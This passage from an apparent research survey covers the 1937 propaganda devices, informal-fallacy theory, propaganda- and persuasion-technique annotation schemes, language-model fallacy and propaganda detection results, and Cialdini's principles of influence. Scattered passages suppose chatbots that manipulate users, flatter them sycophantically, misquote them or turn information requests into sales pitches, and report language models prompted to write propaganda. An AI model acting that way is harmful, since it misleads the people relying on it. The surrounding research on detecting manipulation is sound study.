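In *Glittering Generalities*, Bauer (2024) went through the Institute's papers and found that its own publicity used the devices. "Bad propaganda" worked as name calling, "democracy" as a glittering generality, and "science" as transfer. When Bernays called the Institute unscientific, Miller replied by naming prominent board members instead of explaining the method. Filene had said privately that he wanted "real 'propaganda'" against dangerous pressure groups and would give less money to a merely "scientific" movement.

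The Institute's definition of democracy supports Bauer's case. It counted the freedom to organise for better working conditions among democratic principles, although federal law had protected collective bargaining for only two years and many Americans still opposed it. A speech against unions could therefore fail its test of good propaganda because of its politics, whatever its methods. The Institute's choice of targets was also lopsided. In 1939 Cantril urged Miller to analyse New Deal, union or communist propaganda as well, and noted Miller's usual reply that reactionary propaganda made up at least 90% of the total.

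The Institute was producing propaganda by its own neutral definition, although its charter forbade this. That is embarrassing, but it doesn't make the devices wrong as descriptions. The Lees had admitted that everyone uses them in daily life. Bauer's evidence does more to undermine the idea that a list can be used neutrally. If the labels fit almost any persuader, the findings depend heavily on who chooses the speeches to examine.

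### Politics, war and money

Miller's defenders usually say that he wrote a teaching aid and that critics judged it as a theory. Edgar Dale, a media educator on the board, praised him for reducing complicated logical fallacies to terms a fourteen-year-old could understand. Hobbs and McGee, in *Teaching about Propaganda*, treat the Institute's classroom materials as an early form of media literacy. This defence works well against the complaints about overlap and thin descriptions, but poorly against the experiments, because the teaching was meant to make people harder to fool.

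Sproule argues that the devices fell out of use more because of ideology than because of problems with theory or teaching. They suited a time when opinion leaders wanted the public to distrust agitators like Coughlin. Once many liberals wanted to rally the country against Hitler, an institute that criticized British propaganda as well as German was unwelcome. E. C. Lindeman, a former president of the Institute, resigned from the board in 1941 because he had become a partisan of Roosevelt's foreign policy. By 1942 schools had largely turned to exercises in which students related premises to conclusions, often in made-up or non-political cases.

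The Institute suspended its work in January 1942, saying in its farewell bulletin that opponents of the war effort could misuse its analyses. Miller protested that the real reason was money, since subscribers were not renewing. The congressional committee on un-American activities had also been investigating the Institute, and Schiffrin adds that newspapers attacked Miller as a communist sympathiser. Teachers College put him on leave in 1943 and dismissed him in 1948.

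Politics does explain the timing, since schools kept adopting the list even after Lynd, Bernays and Cantril had all pointed out its faults within months of its publication. But politics explains why teachers dropped the devices better than why researchers did. Researchers were turning to experiments and counts, and would have found the categories unhelpful in any political climate. Scholars also didn't drop the devices completely. *Mass Communications* (Schramm, 1960), a reader for students of the field, still included the Lees' account. Sproule found that the devices regained popularity after Vietnam and Watergate, when Americans again had reason to distrust official messages.

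### One speaker and a silent audience

Miller described a propagandist who hires a hall, fills a stadium and marches a million men in a parade. The Lees added that he rents radio stations. Everyone hears the same words, so the speaker has to appeal to something a whole group shares, such as religion, nationality or occupation. The audience cannot answer. The Institute quoted the journalist Walter Lippmann's description of the private citizen as "a deaf spectator in the back row" in the preface to its first volume.

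The Institute's remedies also depend on this setting. It told students to cut out advertisements and speeches, paste them into a workbook and note the devices in the margin. This exercise requires a fixed text, which other students can check. The Institute also told readers to suspend judgement and ask themselves who the propagandist was and what he wanted. Coughlin's audience could not put those questions to him, but a chatbot's user can ask it directly, and its answer may be further persuasion.

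The devices can still turn up in conversation. The Institute counted word of mouth among the channels of propaganda, and one of its exercises had students argue about a sensitive subject while a friend caught them using the devices. The plain folks device may suit a chatbot better than a politician, because a chatbot can present itself as similar to one particular user. But none of the seven entries covers a persuader who notices that one approach has failed and tries another.

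The Lees' remarks on card stacking apply most directly to a private chat with a chatbot. They excused it among neighbours talking in a village shop, where each made the best case for one side and the others answered back. They worried about "monopolistic" card stacking, in which listeners hear only one side. Someone in a private chat has no neighbours to answer back, and has to find the other side elsewhere or ask the chatbot to argue it.

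## When is a fallacy a fair argument?

Several of the 1937 devices resemble fallacies in logic textbooks. A testimonial is an appeal to authority, the band wagon is an appeal to popular opinion, and name calling is often an attack on the person making an argument. Logicians call an argument a fallacy when it seems to support its conclusion more than it does. They have been listing fallacies for about 2,300 years, and many now think that some arguments of the listed kinds are good.

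### From Aristotle to the textbooks

Aristotle's *Sophistical Refutations* is about debates in which one person defends a thesis and another asks questions, hoping to use the answers to prove the opposite. Aristotle described 13 ways such a proof can seem to succeed but fail, six of which depend on language. In one example, five is two and three, two is even and three is odd, so five is both even and odd. A reader can see that this argument is bad without knowing who is speaking or why.

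Later additions to the list are less clearly fallacies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* traces many of them to John Locke, who in 1690 described three arguments that people use to win agreement or silence an opponent. The *ad verecundiam* makes people ashamed to contradict someone eminent. In the *ad ignorantiam*, the speaker demands that the opponent accept a proof or offer a better one. In the *ad hominem*, in Locke's sense, the speaker draws consequences from the opponent's own principles. Locke thought all three inferior to arguments from evidence but never called them fallacies. In 1826 the logician Richard Whately called the "ad" arguments fallacies only when people used them unfairly.

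By 1961, Irving Copi's influential textbook *Introduction to Logic* listed 18 informal fallacies, 11 from Aristotle's tradition and seven from Locke's. A student who saw them together could easily conclude that citing an expert is the same kind of mistake as arguing that five is even.

In *Fallacies* (1970), the philosopher Charles Hamblin called the standard textbook chapter on fallacies "as debased, worn-out and dogmatic a treatment as could be imagined". He complained that textbook writers followed tradition without understanding its history and made almost no connection to modern logic. When David Hitchcock examined six widely used textbooks in 2023, each in at least its tenth edition, he found little improvement. Hamblin took the textbooks' usual definition of a fallacy to be an argument that "seems to be valid but is not so". In logic, an argument is valid if the truth of its premises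 would guarantee its conclusion. Begging the question is therefore valid, because the conclusion is already among the premises, while a doctor's diagnosis from symptoms is not, however good the evidence.

Gerald Massey added in 1981 that although an argument can be proved valid by showing that it has a valid form, it can't be proved invalid by showing that it has an invalid one, because valid arguments also have invalid forms. For example, "All humans are mortal, Socrates is human, so Socrates is mortal" is valid, but it also fits the pattern "p, q, so r", in which the premises don't guarantee the conclusion.

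Some moves on these lists aren't bad reasoning. The threat "Join our demonstration or we will evict you" gives the listener a real reason to join, though no reason to believe in the cause. The 2024 map by El-Sayed and colleagues also includes threats, and calling them fallacies wouldn't explain what is wrong with them.

### Walton's critical questions

Douglas Walton's *Fallacies* (1998) describes fallacies as common types of argument that have "a strong tendency to go badly wrong" or that people use as deceptive tricks. Walton analysed many of them as misuses of argumentation schemes, which are patterns of everyday reasoning. Each scheme comes with critical questions that help decide whether a particular use is fair.

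In a simple scheme for expert opinion, the premises are that E is an expert in subject S and that E asserts p on the basis of that expertise. The conclusion is p. The critical questions are whether E really is an expert in S and whether E was speaking in a professional capacity. If both answers are yes, the listener should accept p for now, though later information may overturn it. If an answer is unclear, the argument is weak, and if either answer is no, the argument gives p no support. Walton calls the bad argument a fallacy if it also looks correct and seriously obstructs the purpose of the conversation. The scheme Walton preferred was much more complicated (Hansen 2024, *Notes to Fallacies*).

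Other moves can be fair or unfair in the same way.

| Move | A question to ask | Fair use | Unfair use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expert opinion | Is this person an expert on this subject? | Citing a climatologist on climate change | Citing a talk-show host on climate change |
| Popular opinion | Do all these people have good evidence? | Residents agree that a road floods every winter | "Everyone else has a car, so you should too" |
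| Criticism of the speaker | Does the criticism bear on the claim? | A witness has lied under oath before | Rejecting a wetlands plan because its author once hunted without a licence |
| Slippery slope | How likely is each step? | A missed payment triggers a penalty set out in the contract | Without college you will never enjoy life |
| Appeal to pity | Is the issue what to do or what is true? | A family's hardship is a reason to help them | A family's hardship shows that the father is innocent |

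Researchers have turned such questions into templates for language models. *ELLIS Alicante at CQs-Gen 2025* (2025) describes a winning entry in a contest to generate critical questions. The entry's templates include questions about whether a majority has reliable evidence and whether bias might have influenced it.

Walton also held that whether an argument is fair depends on the kind of conversation. Threatening to strike is normal in a wage negotiation but out of place in a discussion of what is true. He once thought that fallacies arise when someone shifts illicitly from one kind of dialogue to another, though he later turned to other explanations. The earlier idea fits a chatbot that answers a request for information with a sales pitch.

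The main weakness of the critical questions is that most have yes-or-no answers, while reliability comes in degrees. A financial adviser who is right somewhat more often than chance is neither a fraud nor much of an authority. Readers can use the questions to decide what to check, but not how much to trust the adviser.

### Rules for a fair discussion

Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst started from the discussion as a whole. Their theory, pragma-dialectics, has ten rules for two people who want to resolve a disagreement reasonably, and any violation counts as a fallacy. A threat breaks the rule against stopping the other person from expressing a view. Using a word in two senses breaks the rule that wording must be clear. Refusing to defend a position when asked is also a fallacy, although the person who refuses has made no argument.

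A set of rules for discussion suits conversation better than a list of bad arguments does. A chatbot that keeps dodging a question about its sources has broken a rule, even if none of its sentences contains a classic fallacy.

But Harvey Siegel and John Biro argue that the central purpose of an argument is to take people from truths they know, or beliefs they have good grounds for, to new ones. The discussion rules don't ensure this, because they let the two sides agree on their starting points. If both start from the same falsehood, they can follow every rule and still reach a false conclusion. A sycophantic chatbot that accepts whatever its user assumes makes this more likely.

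### The same words in numbers

In *A bayesian approach to informal argument fallacies* (2006), the psychologists Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford examined arguments from ignorance, circular arguments and slippery slopes, and showed that each has the same structure as arguments that people widely accept. For example, "Nobody has found a gas leak, so there isn't one" is a strong argument if engineers have searched the building with detectors and a poor one if nobody has looked. In *The rationality of informal argumentation* (2007), Hahn and Oaksford used Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability given new evidence, to set out a theory in which an argument's strength depends on its content.

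Hahn, Harris and Corner, in *Argument Content and Argument Source*, apply the approach to the reliability of the person speaking, which makes it possible to work through an appeal to authority. Suppose someone thinks a claim is as likely to be true as false, so its prior probability is 0.5. An expert endorses such claims 90% of the time when they are true and 20% of the time when they are false. After the expert endorses this one, its probability is:

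(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.45 / 0.55 ≈ 0.82

A paid endorser approves 90% of claims whether they are true or false:

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.45 / 0.90 = 0.50

An expert and an endorser may use the same words, such as "I recommend this treatment", and approve true claims equally often. But the endorser's recommendation should change nobody's mind, because the endorser is just as likely to approve a false claim as a true one, whereas the expert is 4.5 times as likely to approve a true claim as a false one.

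The same arithmetic applies to popularity. If a second expert with the same record independently judges the claim true, its probability rises to about 0.95. If the second expert only repeats the first, the probability stays at 0.82. Agreement among many people may therefore be no stronger evidence than one person's opinion if they are copying one another.

A listener who mistakes the paid endorser for the expert will also arrive at 0.82, by reasoning correctly from a false belief about the speaker. Fake expertise can therefore mislead people who reason well, which supports the decision by El-Sayed and colleagues to classify it as deception.

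Hahn and Oaksford's probabilities are personal degrees of belief. A listener who initially gave the claim a probability of only 0.05 would reach about 0.19 after hearing the real expert. Because Hahn and Oaksford treat a fallacy as an argument with a low probability, the same endorsement could be a good argument for one listener and a fallacy for another. They count this flexibility as an advantage, since people do disagree about the strength of arguments, but it is less helpful to a rater who has to give one answer. The rater could instead judge the endorsement by the 4.5 ratio, which does not depend on the listener's starting probability. However, someone would still have to estimate the ratio, and few experts have a record complete enough for that.

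### Do raters and language models agree on fallacies?

Fallacy datasets define appeal to authority differently. CoCoLoFa, a 2024 dataset of news comments, applies the label when someone insists that a claim is true only because "a valid authority or expert" said so, according to the definitions reproduced in *Label Over Logic?* (2026). The MAFALDA benchmark requires the expertise to be questionable and exempts scientific consensus, according to *Are LLMs Good Zero-Shot Fallacy Classifiers?* (2024). A comment that cites a real climatologist and nothing else could therefore count as a fallacy in CoCoLoFa and a fair argument in MAFALDA.

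*MAFALDA* (Helwe, Calamai and colleagues, 2023) also defines a fallacy in general as an argument whose premises don't entail its conclusion. The paper exempts the appeal to scientific consensus, but taken literally, this definition would make that appeal a fallacy, because a consensus can be wrong.

They relabelled 200 texts from earlier datasets and allowed several correct labels for the same passage. For example, one reader may take "Use disinfectants or you will get Covid-19!" as a plausible warning, while another who knows more about how the virus spreads may see an appeal to fear. They scored people and models by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of flagged fallacies that are correct with the share of actual fallacies found. On specific fallacy types, GPT-3.5 scored 0.138 and four human annotators averaged 0.186, although the humans labelled only 20 texts. On the simpler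 question of whether a passage was fallacious, GPT-3.5 scored 0.627 and the humans averaged 0.749.

Even with more time and expertise, annotators still disagree. In *Fine-grained Fallacy Detection with Human Label Variation* (Ramponi, Daffara and Tonelli, 2025), two experts spent about 380 hours labelling and discussing 1,440 Italian social media posts, using 20 fallacy types. Some of these types, such as name calling and flag waving, are also labels in propaganda datasets. After discussion, the experts' agreement on a measure similar to kappa was 0.62 for where the fallacies were and 0.54 for location and type together.

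The experts' agreement varied widely by type. It was 0.71 for "doubt", defined as questioning the credibility of someone or something, and 0.34 for cherry-picking. This is probably because doubt is visible in the text, while recognising cherry-picking requires knowing what the writer left out. But the definition of doubt covers justified doubt too, so the experts could agree on the label without deciding whether anyone had argued unfairly.

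Newer methods are better at naming fallacies. *Follow My Lead* (2025) reports substantial gains from breaking each definition into yes-or-no steps. In *Beyond Logical Forms*, Papadopulos, Alam and Da San Martino (2026) got better results by combining an argument's abstract form with cues from its context.

Telling a fallacy from a fair argument of the same form is a different skill from recognising the form. Singh, Pathak and Singh (2026), in *Fallacy Benchmarks Measure Scheme Recognition, Not Fallacy Detection*, checked 183 supposedly non-fallacious items from four datasets and found three fair arguments that shared a form with a fallacy. Most of the rest were other kinds of argument or weren't arguments at all, so a detector could score well by recognising forms alone.

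The researchers then had a language model write the missing fair arguments. A classifier trained on CoCoLoFa wrongly flagged 58.9% of these as fallacious, compared with 16.6% of the dataset's own non-fallacious comments. To check that machine-written text wasn't just harder to classify, they also generated arguments on the same topics with a different form. The classifier gave 85.9% of these the fallacy label that matched their new form and only 0.4% the label of the original fallacy, which indicates that it had learned to recognise forms.

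CoCoLoFa defines appeal to authority so strictly that even citing a real expert isn't enough. This may explain some of the flags, but it can't explain most of them, because authority is only one of eight types. Three human annotators, who didn't see the classifier's output, checked 56 new CoCoLoFa arguments and confirmed 53 as valid. The classifier flagged 30 of those 53. The researchers warn against treating these figures as a detector's error rate in everyday use.

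The researchers also tested three large language models without training them on the dataset. The gap between ordinary comments and fair look-alikes was smaller for these models, and it depended on how the researchers asked the question. When Claude Sonnet 5 had to choose from a list of fallacy names or answer "none", it wrongly flagged 24.1% of the ordinary non-fallacious comments and 37.6% of the fair look-alikes. When the researchers asked only whether each argument was fallacious, its error rate was 7.7 percentage points lower for the look-alikes than for the ordinary comments. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed the same reversal, although with the list it wrongly flagged more of both kinds (53.9% and 66.6%) than the trained classifier had. The list of names seems to have led the models to judge arguments more by their form.

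Touché's *Fallacy Detection 2026* (2026) set a harder test than most earlier datasets because the organisers deliberately chose non-fallacious Reddit arguments that resembled fallacies. The best system scored an F1 of 0.807 (Touché, 2026). It missed about 22% of the fallacies and wrongly flagged about 17% of the fair arguments.

Systems that also used rewritten versions of the arguments reached 0.957, but the lower figure is the better guide to ordinary conversation because the organisers produced those versions knowing the correct labels. In their example, a driver's complaint about two unreliable Hondas becomes a claim that every Honda on the road is "a ticking time bomb". Even a simple system based on word frequencies scored 0.875 on text like this.

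### What a ban on forms would catch

A list that bans a form of argument will also flag fair arguments that use it. A chatbot that cites a real cancer specialist uses the same form of argument as one that cites an invented specialist, and the same is true of warnings about real and invented drug interactions. Hitchcock similarly worried that teaching students about fallacies makes them overly critical, so they see fallacies where there are none. J. Anthony Blair replied that such teaching can work if students also learn which standard each fallacy violates.

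A rater using the same list will also miss some misleading arguments. "Every supplement sold here has passed a safety trial, and this one is sold here, so it has passed a safety trial" is logically valid. If the first premise is false, the argument can do as much harm as any fallacy, but the rater would find no bad form in it. The rater would also find none in a selection of true facts that leaves out the one that matters.

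Individual entries on a manipulation list would improve if each came with a critical question. For PUPPET's authority tactic, the question is whether the experts really hold the view. For the false urgency cue in the study by Akbulut and colleagues, it is whether the deadline is real. The gains from yes-or-no steps in *Follow My Lead* suggest that a language model could work through such questions, but the answers often lie outside the conversation. For example, a company can check whether it was paid to promote a product its chatbot recommends, but a rater who has only the transcript usually can't.

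## How did propaganda devices become labels for training and testing language software?

In *Fine-Grained Analysis of Propaganda in News Articles*, Da San Martino, Yu and colleagues (2019) listed 18 propaganda techniques so that software could learn to find them in the news. The list includes name calling and flag-waving, which also appear as labels in fallacy datasets. Earlier researchers had mostly judged whole articles, often giving each one its outlet's label. The computer scientists objected that this produces wrong labels, because propagandistic outlets run some neutral reports to look credible and respected outlets sometimes push an agenda. They had annotators mark the exact words that used each technique. Software trained this way could also show readers why it had flagged an article.

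### Eighteen labels and their sources

The researchers drew on the seven devices as Clyde Miller gave them in a 1939 lecture, at least 24 items in Anthony Weston's logic handbook *A Rulebook for Arguments*, and 69 techniques listed on Wikipedia. They kept techniques that occur in news articles and that a reader can judge without looking anything up. For individual definitions, they also cited Garth Jowett and Victoria O'Donnell's textbook on propaganda, Hobbs and McGee's history of teaching about it, and a paper by Robyn Torok on radicalisation. The last column shows how often each label appears in the finished corpus.

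| Label | What annotators marked | Source cited | Instances |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Loaded language | Words with strong emotional force | Weston | 2,547 |
| Name calling or labelling | A label the audience hates, fears, loves or praises | Miller | 1,294 |
| Repetition | The same message again and again | Torok; Miller | 767 |
| Exaggeration or minimisation | Making something seem larger or smaller than it is | Jowett and O'Donnell | 571 |
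| Doubt | Questioning someone's or something's credibility | None | 562 |
| Appeal to fear or prejudice | Stirring up anxiety about an alternative | None | 367 |
| Flag-waving | Playing on national or group feeling | Hobbs and McGee | 330 |
| Causal oversimplification | Naming one cause where there are several | None | 233 |
| Slogans | A brief, striking phrase | A paper on translating advertising slogans | 172 |
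| Appeal to authority | Offering an authority's word as the only evidence | A conference paper on such appeals | 169 |
| Black-and-white fallacy | Presenting two options as the only ones | Torok | 134 |
| Thought-terminating cliché | A stock phrase that closes discussion | A master's thesis on brainwashing | 95 |
| Whataboutism | Answering criticism with a charge of hypocrisy | A report on the Russian broadcaster RT | 76 |
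| Reductio ad Hitlerum | Linking an idea to a hated group | A law review article | 66 |
| Red herring | Bringing in something irrelevant | Weston; the same law review article | 48 |
| Bandwagon | Saying that everyone else is doing it | Hobbs and McGee | 17 |
| Obfuscation or vagueness | Deliberately unclear words | Weston; a master's thesis on a Steinbeck novel | 17 |
| Straw man | Refuting a distorted version of an opponent's view | Douglas Walton; Weston | 15 |

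Unlike most lists written for chatbots, this one documents its borrowing from the 1937 devices, and its entry for name calling cites Miller directly. The testimonial became a special case of appeal to authority. Glittering generalities have no label of their own, although name calling now includes flattering labels. Plain folks is missing, and so is card stacking, which Miller thought was the hardest device to detect. The researchers left out card stacking because an annotator would have to compare the article with other sources.

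The citations support the definitions but are not evidence that the techniques persuade anyone. Three of the eight most common labels have no citation.

### Marking the words

The corpus contains 451 articles from 48 outlets, totaling about 350,000 words. Of these articles, 372 came from outlets that the rating site Media Bias/Fact Check calls propagandistic, and one website, Freedom Outpost, supplied 133. Software trained on the corpus may therefore learn the style of a few websites along with the propaganda techniques.

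In early trials, ordinary annotators seldom recognised propaganda they agreed with, so the researchers hired professionals. Two annotators read each article separately, with a flowchart and instructions to mark as few words as possible. They then met a third person to settle the final labels, and the work took 395 hours in total.

The researchers measured agreement with gamma, a measure related to kappa for tasks in which annotators choose both the location and the type of each label. Before discussion, the two pairs of annotators reached only 0.30 and 0.34 on location, and 0.24 and 0.28 on location and technique together. The small drop suggests that people who marked the same words usually chose the same technique. Disagreements more often arose because one annotator marked a technique where the other had marked nothing. The final corpus kept 5,921 instances that only one annotator had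 spotted, about four fifths of its 7,485 labels.

After discussion, gamma rose to between 0.39 and 0.74 for location and technique together. But these figures compare each annotator with a final version that annotator had helped write, so they are weak evidence of whether two new readers would mark the same words.

The best of the researchers' own models scored an F1 of 0.39 for finding the marked words and 0.23 for also naming the technique. On the easier task of deciding whether a sentence contained any technique, the best score was 0.61.

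### Scoring a near miss

Da San Martino and colleagues give a system partial credit when the span of text it marks only partly matches a correct one, counting the overlap in characters. Precision is the average share of each span the system marked that overlaps a correct span with the same label. Recall is the average share of each correct span that the system covered. F1 combines precision and recall.

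Suppose the annotators marked "stupid and petty" as loaded language in "how stupid and petty things have become in Washington". With its spaces, the span has 16 characters. A system marks "stupid" (six characters) as loaded language, and wrongly marks "Washington" too:

precision = (6/6 + 0/10) / 2 = 0.50

recall = 6/16 = 0.375

F1 = (2 × 0.50 × 0.375) / (0.50 + 0.375) ≈ 0.43

If the system had labeled "stupid" as name calling, it would have scored 0 on the full task but still 0.43 on location alone. Without the false alarm, it would have scored 0.55, although a reader would probably say it had found the insult. Low scores on this task therefore reflect both real misses and disagreements about where a span starts and stops.

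### From 18 labels to 14, and then to 25

Most later work on the scheme came through shared tasks. In these public contests, teams build systems on the same data, and the organisers score them on texts whose labels the teams haven't seen. *Findings of the NLP4IF-2019 Shared Task on Fine-Grained Propaganda Detection* (2019) describes the first, which used all 18 labels. The best F1 score was about 0.25.

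The next contest, described in *SemEval-2020 Task 11* (Da San Martino, Barrón-Cedeño and colleagues, 2020), had two tasks. Teams could find the spans of text containing propaganda, or name the technique in spans that the organisers had already marked. The organisers also cut the number of labels to 14 because some techniques were too rare for software to learn. They dropped obfuscation, merged whataboutism, straw man and red herring, which all divert attention from the argument, and merged bandwagon with reductio ad Hitlerum, since both judge an idea by who supports it.

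These merges helped the contest but made the output harder to interpret. One label now covered both "90% of citizens support our initiative" and "Do you know who else was doing that? Hitler!"

The organisers added 90 articles, and 44 teams submitted results. The top scores were 0.52 for finding spans and 0.64 for naming techniques. A simple program that used only the length of each span scored 0.25 on naming, higher than two teams.

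*SlavicNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Piskorski, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2025) describes how later organisers added labels. A 2021 contest applied 22 techniques, two of them found only in images, to 950 English memes from public Facebook groups. Its 2024 successor, which *The Hidden Puppet Master* cites as related work, had more than 10,000 memes and added Bulgarian and Macedonian. SemEval-2023 Task 3 returned to news articles, in nine languages, with 23 techniques in six groups. Piskorski and colleagues added false equivalence and appeal to pity for their own contest, bringing the total to 25.

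| Group | What the text does | Techniques |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attack on reputation | Targets people or organisations instead of the topic | Name calling, guilt by association, doubt, appeal to hypocrisy, questioning the reputation |
| Justification | Backs a statement with an explanation or appeal | Flag-waving; appeals to authority, popularity, fear or prejudice, and values |
| Simplification | Oversimplifies causes, consequences or choices | Causal and consequential oversimplification, false dilemma, false equivalence |
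| Distraction | Draws attention away from the main topic | Straw man, whataboutism, red herring, appeal to pity |
| Call | Urges the reader to act or think in a certain way | Slogans, conversation killer, appeal to time |
| Manipulative wording | Uses loaded, confusing or exaggerated language | Loaded language, obfuscation, exaggeration or minimisation, repetition |

The 2025 contest covered parliamentary debates in Bulgarian, Croatian, Polish and Slovene, along with Russian texts on politics and society. In *A Corpus of Persuasion Techniques in Slavic Languages* (2026), Piskorski, Dimitrov and colleagues released 222 of the documents in Bulgarian, Polish and Russian, with labels for spans and sentences.

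### From "propaganda" to "persuasion"

As the list grew, its name changed from "propaganda techniques" in the 2019 and 2020 contests to "persuasion techniques" in the later ones. The Slavic papers of 2025 and 2026 even list the 2020 contest as "Detection of Persuasion Techniques in News Articles". A 2025 contest on Ukrainian social media used a subset of the labels and called them manipulation.

In 2020, Da San Martino and colleagues adopted the Institute for Propaganda Analysis's definition, under which propaganda must be deliberate. The old name, "propaganda", therefore implied an intent that annotators could not confirm, because they saw only the text. *Findings of the NLP4IF-2019 Shared Task on Fine-Grained Propaganda Detection* acknowledges that intent is hard to prove but says researchers can analyse the language.

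A positive label therefore did not show that a text was propaganda. The 2020 examples illustrate repetition with a passage from Martin Luther King's "I have a dream" speech, and name calling with a headline in which the World Health Organization calls the coronavirus "Public Enemy Number 1". The organisers warned that "not everything that appears to be propaganda actually is".

"Persuasion" is more accurate, but it makes a positive label a much weaker finding. In the 2026 corpus, 50% of the Bulgarian sentences, 46% of the Polish and 59% of the Russian contain at least one technique. Members of parliament are there to persuade one another, so a label that fits about half of what they say can't count as evidence of wrongdoing. Yet some definitions still describe a fault, such as deliberate vagueness, and one group is called manipulative wording. A developer who trained a manipulation filter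 on all 25 labels would be treating appeals to shared values as manipulation, just like straw man arguments.

### How well do language models apply the labels?

In the 2025 contest, the best systems scored around 0.9 at deciding whether a paragraph contained any technique. So many paragraphs did that a system flagging every one would have scored about 0.70 in Bulgarian and 0.78 in Polish. No system scored above 0.5 at naming which techniques were used, and the organisers judged performance too poor to be usable even for the easier techniques.

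The contest reported two average scores for naming techniques. Macro F1 gives every technique equal weight, while micro F1 counts every instance equally, so common techniques dominate it. Jose and Greenstadt (2025), in *LLMs for Detection and Classification of Persuasion Techniques in Slavic Parliamentary Debates*, gave written instructions to two OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and o4-mini, instead of training a system on labelled examples. They split the definitions between two prompts to avoid overloading the models. Their approach had the best macro F1 in four of the five languages, but smaller models trained on labelled examples had the best micro F1 in three. This suggests that general-purpose models perform better on rare techniques, which have few examples for training.

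In 2026, Piskorski and colleagues also tested five language models without training them on the task. When asked to identify only the six broad groups, the models had micro F1 scores between 0.25 and 0.40. They were best at attacks on reputation and manipulative wording, and much worse at distraction and calls. All five, including GPT-4.1 mini and Llama 3.3, are small or old by late-2026 standards, so current models may do considerably better. But even a strong model will lose points on labels that trained readers disagree about.

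*Fine-grained Narrative Classification in Biased News Articles* (2025) proposes having the model choose a broad group first and then a technique within it, as human annotators tend to do. *A Browser-based Open Source Assistant for Multimodal Content Verification* (2026) describes a tool that people who check online content can already use to highlight sentences containing any of 23 techniques. Its classifier averages 0.24 on macro F1 and 0.42 on micro F1, and users can move a slider to hide lower-confidence labels.

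### Detecting propaganda written by models

Jose, Roongta and Greenstadt (2026), in *When Agents Persuade*, used the 2019 labels to study text written by language models. They trained one detector to decide whether a whole article was propaganda, and it reached an F1 of 0.98. A second detector, which looked for six common techniques in each sentence, averaged 0.82. Their attempt to find the exact phrases scored only 0.30.

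The researchers took thesis statements from 1,000 news articles and asked GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Mistral Small 3 to write both propaganda and ordinary articles from them. The first detector classified 99% of GPT-4o's and Mistral's propaganda as propaganda, and 77% of Llama's. It also misclassified 14.4% of Llama's ordinary articles and 24.5% of Mistral's as propaganda, but none of GPT-4o's. On a sample of 200 Llama articles, its agreement (kappa) with each of three human annotators was between 0.86 and 0.97. The second detector agreed poorly with the annotators on the technique labeled "doubt", so the researchers left that technique out of the comparison.

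All three models used more loaded language, exaggeration and flag-waving than human propagandists did. GPT-4o used flag-waving three times as often as the humans and appeals to fear four times as often. The exception was name calling, which GPT-4o used about as much as the humans, Mistral about half as much and Llama a third as much. These differences may arise partly because the researchers told the models to write in the style of propaganda, whereas the human articles came from news websites.

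The detector's mistakes show that it relies heavily on wording. It can mark a sentence as name calling when a reporter is quoting fans who called a goalkeeper "useless". It marked "praying for our state following the earthquake" as flag-waving, and a report that sugar prices were "languishing" as loaded language.

Jose and colleagues also retrained Llama on pairs of articles about the same thesis, one propagandistic and one not, to make it favour the non-propagandistic kind. With the most effective method, the share of its articles that the detector classified as propaganda fell from 77% to 10%, and the average number of techniques per article fell from 24.1 to 1.8. Two annotators who read 50 of the new articles found almost no propaganda in them. The researchers didn't test whether the articles had also become less misleading or less persuasive.

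### Beyond the wording

The scheme works best on short, emotive phrases in a single text. Loaded language and name calling make up just over half of the 2019 labels, and systems in the 2020 contest recognised them fairly well. Because the annotators marked exact words, a reader can check a label and disagree with it.

The scheme excludes omission by design and has no label for card stacking. *MediaEval 2026 Shared Task* (Pastor, 2026) announced a contest on a related gap, social media posts whose message is implied.

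Truth is a harder case because several labels depend on it, despite the rule that annotators should need no outside information. One of the 2020 examples of exaggeration or minimisation is Donald Trump's statement that the coronavirus risk to Americans "remains very low". As with the appeals to fear in the study by Akbulut and colleagues, the label depends on how large the risk really was. To label a causal oversimplification, annotators likewise need some idea of what the other causes were.

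Other labels depend on what came earlier in the text. Piskorski and colleagues report that annotators had particular trouble with straw men, because they had to remember what the opponent had said, and with whataboutism and red herrings, because they had to notice that the subject had changed. A detector that processes one sentence at a time lacks that context. In a chat, it would miss a bot that misquotes what the user said ten turns ago, unless the wording of the reply was also suspicious.

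The labels also contain no information about the reader. When *The Hidden Puppet Master* applied four existing methods for detecting manipulation and persuasion to its conversations, the methods' scores did not track how much people's beliefs had changed.

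## What are Cialdini's principles of influence, and how strong is the evidence for them?

The social psychologist Robert Cialdini studied why people say yes to requests, rather than features of a text such as loaded language and name calling. He began with laboratory experiments, mostly on college students. He couldn't learn from these how much his findings mattered outside the university, so he also spent nearly three years among people who persuade for a living.

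Cialdini's *Influence*, first published in 1984, describes how he did his research. He answered newspaper advertisements for sales trainees and learned how companies sold encyclopedias, vacuum cleaners and dance lessons. He also read sales manuals and interviewed fraud investigators. *The Power of Persuasion*, in Stanford Social Innovation Review, adds that he worked at a restaurant, a public relations firm, two advertising agencies and two charities. According to Selling Power (2010), he hid his purpose while he worked and revealed it at the end of each sales job.

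Cialdini sorted most of the tactics he saw into six groups, each based on one principle. He left out simple self-interest because he took it for granted that people like a good deal. In *The Business of Influence*, Rhoads and Cialdini defend this reliance on observed tactics by arguing that tactics in wide use are probably effective, since salespeople whose methods fail go out of business and those whose methods work pass them on to trainees. That is a good reason to test a tactic, but it doesn't prove that the tactic works, because a company can prosper from its product and still teach its trainees a useless line.

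| Principle | The tendency | A persuader's use of it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reciprocity | People feel they should repay what others give them | A charity encloses free address labels with its appeal |
| Commitment and consistency | Once people have taken a stand, they try to act in line with it | A campaigner asks for a signature first and money later |
| Social proof | People treat what others do as a guide to what is right | An advertiser calls a toothpaste the best-selling brand |
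| Liking | People say yes more readily to those they know and like | A host invites friends home to buy Tupperware |
| Authority | People defer to experts and officials | A receptionist mentions an estate agent's 20 years of experience |
| Scarcity | Things seem more valuable as they become less available | A shop advertises the "last three days" of a sale |
| Unity | People are more open to someone who shares their identity | A fundraiser tells students "I'm a student, too" |

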